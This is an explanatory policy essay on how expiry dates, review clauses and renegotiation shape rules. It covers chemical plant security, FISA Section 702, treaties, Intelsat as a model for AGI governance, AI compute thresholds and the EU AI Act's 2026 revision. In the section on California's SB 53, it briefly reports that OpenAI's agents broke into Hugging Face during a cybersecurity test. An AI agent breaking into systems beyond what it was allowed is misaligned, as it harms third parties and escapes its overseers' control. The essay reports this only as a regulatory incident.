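According to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*, the chemical industry's main trade groups urged Congress to renew the programme. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, complained that ending it with no alternative had caused confusion in the industry. As path dependence predicts, the regulated companies tried to protect a rule they had paid to comply with, but renewal required a vote in a crowded Senate calendar, so their opponent could block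 it simply by delaying.

Three years later, the programme has not returned. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that plants can no longer check staff for links to terrorism, because private companies have no access to the terrorist watchlist. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, though wider cuts at the agency probably explain part of that.

### A power that Congress kept renewing

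Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. The agencies also pick up messages Americans send to those foreigners. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

Congress renewed the power in 2012 without substantive changes. By 2024 the court that supervises the programme had spent years criticising the FBI for improper searches of Americans' messages, and Congress tightened the rules on those searches when it renewed the power again. A proposal to require a warrant for them failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. If the law had been permanent, its critics would have struggled to get even the smaller changes, since the intelligence agencies' supporters could have ignored the critics.

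The next deadline, which Congress had moved to 12 June 2026, went worse. Seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat an extension in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House then failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. That put the surveillance power on course for its first lapse. Part of the dispute was about who should run the intelligence agencies until a permanent chief took over, not about surveillance rules, according to DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026).

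Expiry dates attract disputes because anyone who can block a renewal can ask for something in return. Texas closes most state agencies on a set date, usually after 12 years, unless its legislature renews them. Legislators and a dedicated staff review each agency first, and most agencies survive with changes. But in 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used the renewal of the state medical board as leverage for a bill on which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to renew the board, and the toilet bill failed.

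When legislators cannot agree on what to do with an expiring law, they often extend it briefly. A 2015 American law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and a stopgap now extends it until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities want Congress to extend it through 2035. Repeated short extensions have the drawbacks of an expiry date without the review that was supposed to justify it.

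Governments also use expiry dates to get rid of rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered energy agencies to put expiry dates into many of their regulations, with extensions of up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose 5 December 2026 for some of its rules, then partly withdrew that decision. It sent the White House another version in November. *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) suggests that this version will extend some of the rules. An agency that is short of staff or dislikes a rule can let the rule expire without having to argue that it is bad.

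### How often do treaties have end dates?

Governments often put end dates in treaties. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) examines a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security between 1925 and 2004. Most had a limited duration, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones.

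According to Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, states more often limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how it will work out, and less often when renegotiating would be expensive. To test this, Koremenos had one group of coders judge the uncertainty surrounding each agreement and another record its terms, so that neither assessment could influence the other. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that existing agreements and organisations also affect this choice.

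The best example is the 1962 coffee agreement, in which exporting and importing countries sought to raise the price by limiting exports. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large quotas, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. They could all sign because the agreement would end after five years. Members then negotiated new quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*).

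In 1989 the members could not agree on new quotas, the limits ended, and the price of coffee roughly halved within months. Koremenos counts the end of the cartel as a success because the United States had joined to keep Latin America on its side in the Cold War and no longer needed to. Growers who lost half their income would be unlikely to agree. The deadline had worked for 27 years because importers and exporters both wanted some agreement, and it stopped working when the United States, the largest importer, no longer did.

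End dates may also make a first agreement easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without end dates took twice as long to negotiate. The difference may be partly due to subject matter, since states tend to make their most ambitious treaties permanent. None of these studies measured whether states corrected mistakes better in treaties with end dates than in permanent ones.

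Bilateral investment treaties, which let foreign investors sue a government before international arbitrators, offer some evidence on whether expiry dates make reform easier. Nearly all of them have an initial term, usually ten years, after which either side can leave. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?*, followed 2,043 of these treaties that took effect between 1962 and 2007. They found only 177 renegotiations by 2010, about a quarter of them in a treaty's first nine years. So the end of the initial term rarely prompted a change, and governments that agreed on a change often didn't wait for the term to end.

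Lawsuits made more difference. Haftel and Thompson estimate that states renegotiate about 15 per cent of these treaties within 30 years if investors have sued neither government, and about 25 per cent if the two governments have faced at least three claims over the previous three years. South Africa, for instance, reconsidered its treaties after European mining investors challenged its policy of increasing black ownership. Claims against other countries had no such effect. Renegotiation was also more likely after a government changed political orientation or joined the EU. Since then, states have renegotiated or terminated about 300 of more than 3,000 investment agreements, according to *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* by Thompson, Broude and Haftel.

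Governments seem to repair rules that have hurt them, and an expiry date set years in advance can't ensure that the harm has happened by then. But once it has, a limited term does help, because a government that wants out can threaten to leave when the term ends. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up a similar threat in 1995, when they made the treaty permanent.

### Intelsat: an interim deal that members did replace

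In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some directors chosen by the president, to build a world satellite network with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat, which would own the network. COMSAT managed the network.

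Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic, and the United States received about 60 per cent. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 per cent between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. For important decisions, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5 per cent, which meant some European support. If there was no agreement on budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, it needed only 8.5 per cent from partners. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly that much between them, so the Europeans could only delay such decisions.

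The Europeans considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on the options, and the United States had to call a conference, which opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

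The new agreements capped the United States' vote at 40 per cent, however much it used the system. They moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition until 1979, and allowed members to set up separate regional systems under certain conditions. These changes reduced the power of the strongest member, which had tried to prolong the interim terms.

Intelsat's interim agreements had a target date for their replacement but no automatic end, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to settle. It could also veto the new agreements, which needed the consent of members holding two thirds of the investment. It gave way, probably because it had founded Intelsat to win friends during the Cold War and keeping control would have defeated that purpose. The promise to renegotiate also included a report, a host and a start date. That was more than the UN's members had when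 they agreed in 1955 to review the Charter at an "appropriate time", but never held the review.

| Rule | Flaw recognised | Who had to agree | Time taken | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee quotas of 1962 | At signing | Main exporters and importers | 6 years to the first new quotas | Replacement by new agreements |
| Intelsat's interim terms | At signing, 1964 | Two thirds of members, in effect including the US | Over 8 years | Replacement |
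| US chemical plant security | By 2021 | House, Senate and president | Lapsed in 2023, not restored by late 2026 | No repair |
| Section 702 searches | About 2018 | House, Senate and president | About 6 years | Amendment at renewal |

### Could Intelsat be a model for AI?

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought propose copying this arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. If governments decide to build AGI together, a few allies could sign interim agreements quickly. The United States would have the most votes, important decisions would need some allied support, and the members would settle permanent terms later. They argue only that this design might be feasible,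 not that a joint project is a good idea.

The analogy is strongest on speed. Intelsat went from an American law to a signed international agreement in two years, partly because negotiators could put off their disagreements. The United States led in satellites, as it does in AI, and both technologies matter for commerce and national power. Its allies now have more bargaining power than the Europeans did in 1964, since advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. That would help them when the interim terms came up for replacement, though they might also hold out longer before signing.

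The analogy is much weaker for the promise to renegotiate. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, but a country that leads in AI can use it to speed up its own research, so its lead may grow. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. It might also sign and later refuse to give anything up, since the interim terms would stay in force. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger loses out by accepting terms that make it hard to leave. By that reasoning, the United States would insist on an easy exit, which would weaken its partners further.

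MacAskill's follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), draws heavily on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. But MacAskill thinks much of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI. The comparison of the IMF and the World Bank suggests that members can win better terms when they could take their business elsewhere, and a monopoly would remove that option.

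Some early decisions would also be impossible to reverse. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions, and one reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many governments could hardly stop the technology from spreading. A second round of talks could change how votes are divided, but it could not take back a copied model. COMSAT was also easier to control than today's developers would be, because Congress created it for the purpose, while the leading AI companies already own their systems.

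An interim AI treaty could make a stronger promise of reform by setting in advance what happens if talks fail. For example, the leading country's share of the vote might fall automatically from 60 to 40 per cent after four years unless the members agreed otherwise. The leader would then have to bargain to keep its 60 per cent. It would have to accept this rule at the start, and is most likely to do so while it still needs the other members' chips, money or approval.

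### End dates and reviews in AI laws

Lawmakers have put several end dates and review duties into AI laws and bills.

| Law or proposal | What ends or comes up for review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Policy Act (2024) | The whole law, first in May 2025, now in July 2027 | In force, renewed once |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, every five years from August 2024 | In force; renews itself unless Parliament or Council objects |
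| EU AI Act (2024) | The Act as a whole, by August 2029 and then every four years | General review not yet due |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | The definitions of the models and developers it covers, yearly from January 2027 | First review due within weeks |
| Federal ban on state AI rules (2025) | The ban, after ten years | Passed the House; the Senate removed it |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | A federal testing programme, after seven years | Not passed |
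| Federal override of state AI laws (2026 draft) | The override, after three years | Not passed |

The only completed test of an expiry date was in Utah, and it went well. A state law required businesses to tell customers in some situations that they were dealing with AI, and it was set to expire after a year. In 2025 the legislature extended the law by more than two years and narrowed the requirement to cases where the customer asks or the stakes are high. Supporters of sunset clauses hope for this kind of revision, but the law was modest and few people wanted it repealed.

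Under the EU's clause on delegated acts, the Commission's power renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council ends it. Like tacit acceptance in shipping treaties, this default protects a rule from neglect and crowded calendars, but it gives critics less leverage than a true sunset clause. California's yearly reviews give critics even less, because state officials can only recommend changes and the definitions stay the same until legislators act.

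End dates serve a different purpose in the federal proposals to stop states from regulating AI, where they are a concession to people who oppose any such ban. The House approved a ten-year ban in May 2025. Senators discussed cutting it to five years, but the deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The later draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed only three years and still stalled. Opponents may suspect that Congress would extend a temporary ban, as it often extends temporary laws. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 dies, so its supporters must start again under a Democratic majority.

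A short federal override could also leave Congress with very little evidence about which state AI rules work, even if Congress let it end on time. The investment treaties suggest that governments learn mostly from rules they have lived under, and the override would mean three years without state AI rules.

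## Can a compute threshold be changed when it stops tracking risk?

Utah's legislature revised its AI law because the law was about to expire. Compute thresholds have no expiry date, so they change only if someone decides to change them. No government appears to have revised a threshold already in force, although this should be easy, since it usually means changing a single number and the EU has a quick procedure for it. Two of the first American thresholds no longer exist.

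### Why regulators chose training compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips of the kind leading developers used in 2024, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations if they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days. That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's of 10<sup>26</sup>.

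Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Among models of about the same age, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the largest training runs. A regulator can therefore find the models worth examining without knowing which abilities to look for. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold affects a few rich companies but not universities or small firms. Outsiders can check a developer's figure against chip purchases or cloud bills. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

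Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter that selects models for closer inspection, not as a measure of danger. Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung agree in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), where they call training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advise against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. This is a strong argument, because a filter can be useful despite some mistakes. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time on tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because nobody may examine it.

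Five thresholds show the range of legal forms:

| Rule | Line | Legal form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10<sup>25</sup> | EU regulation | In force |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Presidential order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US chip export rule (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Commerce Department rule | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | State law | In force |
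| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> | State law | Enacted |

President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report, and to keep the definition up to date. The order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was to apply only until the department issued its definition, which it never did. California and New York copied this temporary figure.

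The export rule mainly limited sales of AI chips, but it also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model anyone could download, so its effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. None of the other four rules had a feature like this.

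### How a fixed number goes wrong

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If training efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take a ninth of that, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, in two years. California's law would cover the model trained today but miss an equally capable one trained two years later. To keep covering that capability, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by nearly 90 per cent within two years.

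A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency is close to the best-known published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency grows 2.8 times a year, or 8 times over two years. But the paper's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which implies growth of anywhere from 3 to 28 times over two years. The estimate also rests on general language tests, and the rate for a particular danger, such as skill at cyberattacks, could be quite different. A regulator who lowered the threshold each year by a formula could soon have it far too high or too low.

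Training compute also misses some sources of a model's ability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examine several, especially the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model often does better when it works on a problem for longer, but that work doesn't count as training. They give an example of how much of this computation could substitute for training compute, but warn that the ratio varies by task. They still support compute thresholds because they think no other measure identifies worrying models so easily in advance.

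After initial training, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. This can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. Epoch AI estimated that R1's underlying model was trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Later that year Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model.

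SB 53 deals with part of this problem. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a model's compute total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages, but a model that uses little compute in every stage still falls below it.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to count toward a compute threshold because the small model gains some of the large one's ability without repeating its training run. New York's legislature tried to cover this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 by including models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

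More models are crossing the compute thresholds because developers are spending more. When EU negotiators agreed on 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in December 2023, they had GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models in mind. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above that threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months.

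### Should the number go up or down?

How a compute threshold should change depends on its purpose. One meant to catch a certain level of danger should fall as efficiency improves, while one meant to catch the most advanced models should rise as budgets grow.

If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations in December 2023 takes about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> now. The leading models use about 10<sup>27</sup>, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). An official asked to update the EU's threshold could therefore defend any number between these two figures, the higher of which is more than 2,000 times the lower.

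The laws only partly settle whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. California's yearly review must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold. But the legislature also conceded in *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier might one day need further legislation. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reprinted by the German consultancy DATUREX, says thresholds should "reflect the state of the art". That also suggests raising them, but the first reason it gives for a change is algorithmic improvement, which suggests lowering them.

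Lowering the threshold soon becomes impractical. The Commission uses a separate guideline of 10<sup>23</sup> to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models of that size by mid-2025. A threshold near that level would no longer single out a few companies, which is the measure's main advantage. So it seems better to let compute thresholds follow the frontier and to deal with older abilities in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a model as capable as last year's most worrying one may then face no duties if a small company builds it cheaply.

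### Who can change each threshold?

The EU has the quickest procedure for changing a threshold without repealing the rule. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary (delegated acts let the Commission change non-essential parts of a law). Under Article 97, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. They have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

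Objecting to a change is hard because it takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments. If neither objects, the change takes effect, as with tacit acceptance in shipping treaties. But only the Commission can start the process, and it also judges when a change is necessary. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April, experts and national governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

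The Act also has ways to correct individual cases without changing the threshold. Crossing 10<sup>25</sup> creates only a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". Its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These exceptions make an outdated threshold less harmful, and so less urgent to fix.

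In the United States, a president can change an executive order alone, and the Commerce Department can change its own export rules. The compute threshold in the executive order lasted 15 months, and the one in the export rules lasted four. The officials who could have revised the thresholds objected to the rules as a whole, so they had no reason to look for better numbers.

California's lawmakers delegated less power to change which AI models their legislation would cover with each successive version. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary. The July 2025 version of SB 53 gave this power to the attorney general, but the legislature had removed it by September. The remaining provision lets the Department of Technology offer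 the legislature guidance, according to a California Assembly analysis. Business groups had opposed the July version unless lawmakers amended it, though that does not prove they asked for this change.

The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's online register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), presents the review as a sign that the law "is designed to evolve". That is a little generous, because the review can only recommend changes.

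| Threshold | Flaw recognised | Who has to agree to a change | Time so far | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024, in the Act itself | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Over 2 years | No change |
| US executive order | 2023, in the order itself | The president | 15 months | Repealed |
| US chip export rule | By May 2025 | The Commerce Department | 4 months | Repealed |
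| SB 53 | 2025, in the law itself | Assembly, Senate and governor | Over 1 year | No change; first review due |
| RAISE Act | By 2025 | Assembly, Senate and governor | About 1 year | No change |

The record is short because California's review is not yet due and New York's law is barely a year old. Only the Commission has had both the power and the time to revise a threshold it wanted to keep.

An incident may push California to act sooner than the review does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, a state official told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He meant the law's definition of a reportable incident, since OpenAI is large enough to be covered. A better compute threshold would therefore not have made the attack reportable. The Department of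 Technology had stopped taking public comments on its definitions on 1 June, before the break-in.

Newsom ordered a separate review in September. In November it recommended independent testing, wider incident reporting and baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If lawmakers follow that wording literally, every AI company will have duties, and the compute threshold will decide only which companies have the heaviest ones. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Democrats control both chambers and the governorship, so the three veto players probably have similar enough views to agree.

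Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California can manage without an agency that updates the law because its legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. Congress can take years to correct a law even when nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong, so the group wants any federal version of SB 53 to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers. This seems right, and the fate of the chemical plant programme supports it.

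### What could make a number stick?

Disagreement over the direction of change may be the biggest obstacle. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>, and one veto player wants to lower it to 10<sup>25</sup> to catch models trained with less compute, while another wants to raise it to 10<sup>27</sup> to exempt everyone but the leaders. Each would block the other's change, even if both sincerely consider the current number outdated. The winset is empty, as it was for the three states and their testing rule.

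The dispute over where to set a compute threshold is already under way in Washington. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups, so the rule would protect the companies it was meant to restrain. The size of those costs depends on the duties attached to the threshold. As the industry grows, more companies will cross any fixed threshold, but that is at least as good an argument for an agency with the power to raise it as for starting it higher.

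A threshold also becomes harder to change once other governments copy it. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California's Department of Technology must consider the thresholds other governments use, and must follow a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes. If every state looks to the others before changing its threshold, none may go first. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues for keeping definitions aligned so that developers don't face a dozen sets of rules. The argument is sound, but it makes a correction by any single state look like a new burden.

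Copying between jurisdictions has not produced a single worldwide threshold. The thresholds in the EU and the American states differ by a factor of ten, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the size of the models covered among the main differences between frameworks. A developer selling in both markets already has to track two thresholds.

Companies also plan around a threshold, and the training run for a large model takes months to prepare. California accounts for this by requiring the department to prefer definitions that let developers know early whether the law applies to them. Bertuzzi describes the EU's problem as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. But there is little direct evidence that compliance planning has stopped a revision. A company just above the threshold would gain from raising it, however much it had spent on compliance, so planning is more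 likely to delay lowering a threshold than raising it.

The lack of an agreed substitute probably matters more. California's review must also favour definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all of these criteria, while most alternatives do badly on at least one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, called for governments to be able to replace the metric as well as update its value. The law allows the department to recommend a replacement, but its criteria favour keeping compute. The Commission has made a similar choice. According to LexisNexis, it gave priority to the threshold review and postponed work on the broader criteria for systemic risk in the same note.

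### Would capability or company size work better?

A capability threshold applies when a model can do something dangerous, such as give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It is tied more directly to the harm than a compute threshold is, and more efficient training does not make it obsolete. But nobody can apply it until the model exists, and by then the developer may already be using the model internally. Tests can miss abilities, as the British institute's founders warned, and a developer who wants to avoid duties has a reason not to test thoroughly. A law based on test scores would also need revising more often than one based on compute, because a score that looked alarming in 2024 may be ordinary in 2026.

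Company size is easier to check. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers above the compute line whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, up from $100 million in the July 2025 version. A Michigan bill does not use compute and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. Michigan's spending test seems better, because start-ups can raise billions from investors before they have much revenue. Neither test would catch a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

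California applies its strictest duties only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue conditions. When many firms can afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the revenue condition will still exempt the small ones from those duties. But a second condition can only narrow the law, so a rich company whose most capable model used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still not be covered at all.

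Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use compute to decide whom to examine, and evidence about capability and risk to decide what happens next. Anthropic's draft bill roughly follows this design. The government could block a model above the compute threshold only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Under this design, a threshold that is somewhat too low does limited harm, so getting it exactly right matters less.

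Lawmakers could also make the threshold change by default, as the American export rule would have done. For example, it could rise each January to a tenth of the compute used in the previous year's largest training run, unless the regulator objected. This would require developers to disclose their compute, which many no longer publish.

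## What did the first revision of the EU AI Act show?

The Commission has not changed its compute threshold, but the EU has already rewritten other parts of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the Act's second anniversary. Its main purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties had been set to start on 2 August.

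### Who has to agree to an EU law?

Only the Commission can propose an EU law. The Parliament then has to approve it by a majority, and the Council by a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. No government can block a law alone, as it could at the WTO, but Germany, France, Italy and any fourth government together could.

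Veto player theory would therefore count the Commission, the Parliament and the Council as veto players. The Commission matters most at the start, because neither of the other two could have begun the revision without it. In practice, negotiators from all three settle the text in private meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and Council then vote on the result. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments do not have to ratify it.

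### The standards that came too late

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, leave the details to technical standards. The law presumes that a system complies if the company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and the EU's Official Journal lists. Without standards, each company has to guess what "appropriate" means, and a regulator may later disagree.

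The Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, before lawmakers had agreed on the Act. Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service writes in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Some member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

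CEN and CENELEC cannot formally block a law, but their delay in writing standards had much the same effect as a veto, because lawmakers were unwilling to enforce duties that companies had no agreed way to meet. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and outsiders cannot easily tell ordinary slowness from stalling. That is a good reason for the Commission to make the process more transparent, as the European Ombudsman requested in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

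### How the deadline produced a deal

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the revision |
| 26 March 2026 | The Parliament adopts its amendments |
| 28 April | Talks fail after 12 hours |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal after nine hours |
| 16 June | The Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council approves it |
| 8 July | The presidents of both institutions sign it |
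| 24 July | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 27 July | It takes effect |

The whole revision took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) had proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Parliament and Council preferred to make those two dates fixed starting points in the law.

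All three institutions had agreed on the dates before the talks of 28 April, according to IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that those talks failed. The dispute was over AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The Parliament, with German support, wanted to leave some or all of these products mainly to those laws, according to Conventus Law, a legal publisher. The May deal did this only for machinery. For other products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where an existing safety law protects people well enough to take precedence over the AI Act's requirements.

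The approaching deadline made the Act easier to revise because leaving it unchanged was about to become worse. On 2 August, companies would have had legal duties with no standards to follow and, in some countries, no authority to consult. Almost nobody in the talks wanted that, so a postponement had enough support to pass. But the deadline also gave leverage to negotiators with other demands, as expiry dates do, because they could hold up a delay that almost everyone wanted.

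By June the Parliament could only accept or reject the deal. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Council had promised on 13 May to approve the agreed text. The Parliament did not vote on amendments from the conservative ECR group, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The group had said it would abstain because the text simplified too little. Abstaining is what one would expect from members who wanted more change but preferred the compromise to the old timetable.

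A second bill suggests that the 2 August deadline sped up the AI bill. On the same day as the AI proposal, the Commission published another omnibus on data and cybersecurity rules, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same institutions had to agree to both, but the AI bill got "utmost priority" because of the deadline, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. National governments agreed on their position on the data bill only on 21 October, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. By then the AI bill had been law for almost three months. The data bill is also more controversial because it would weaken privacy rules, so the deadline probably explains only part of the difference.

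The Act's own review clause played no part, since no general review was due yet.

### What changed and what stayed

Duties for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and border control, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The revision confirms that companies can keep selling new units of an exempt model, so each month of delay adds systems that may never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities are not exempt, but have until August 2030 to comply.

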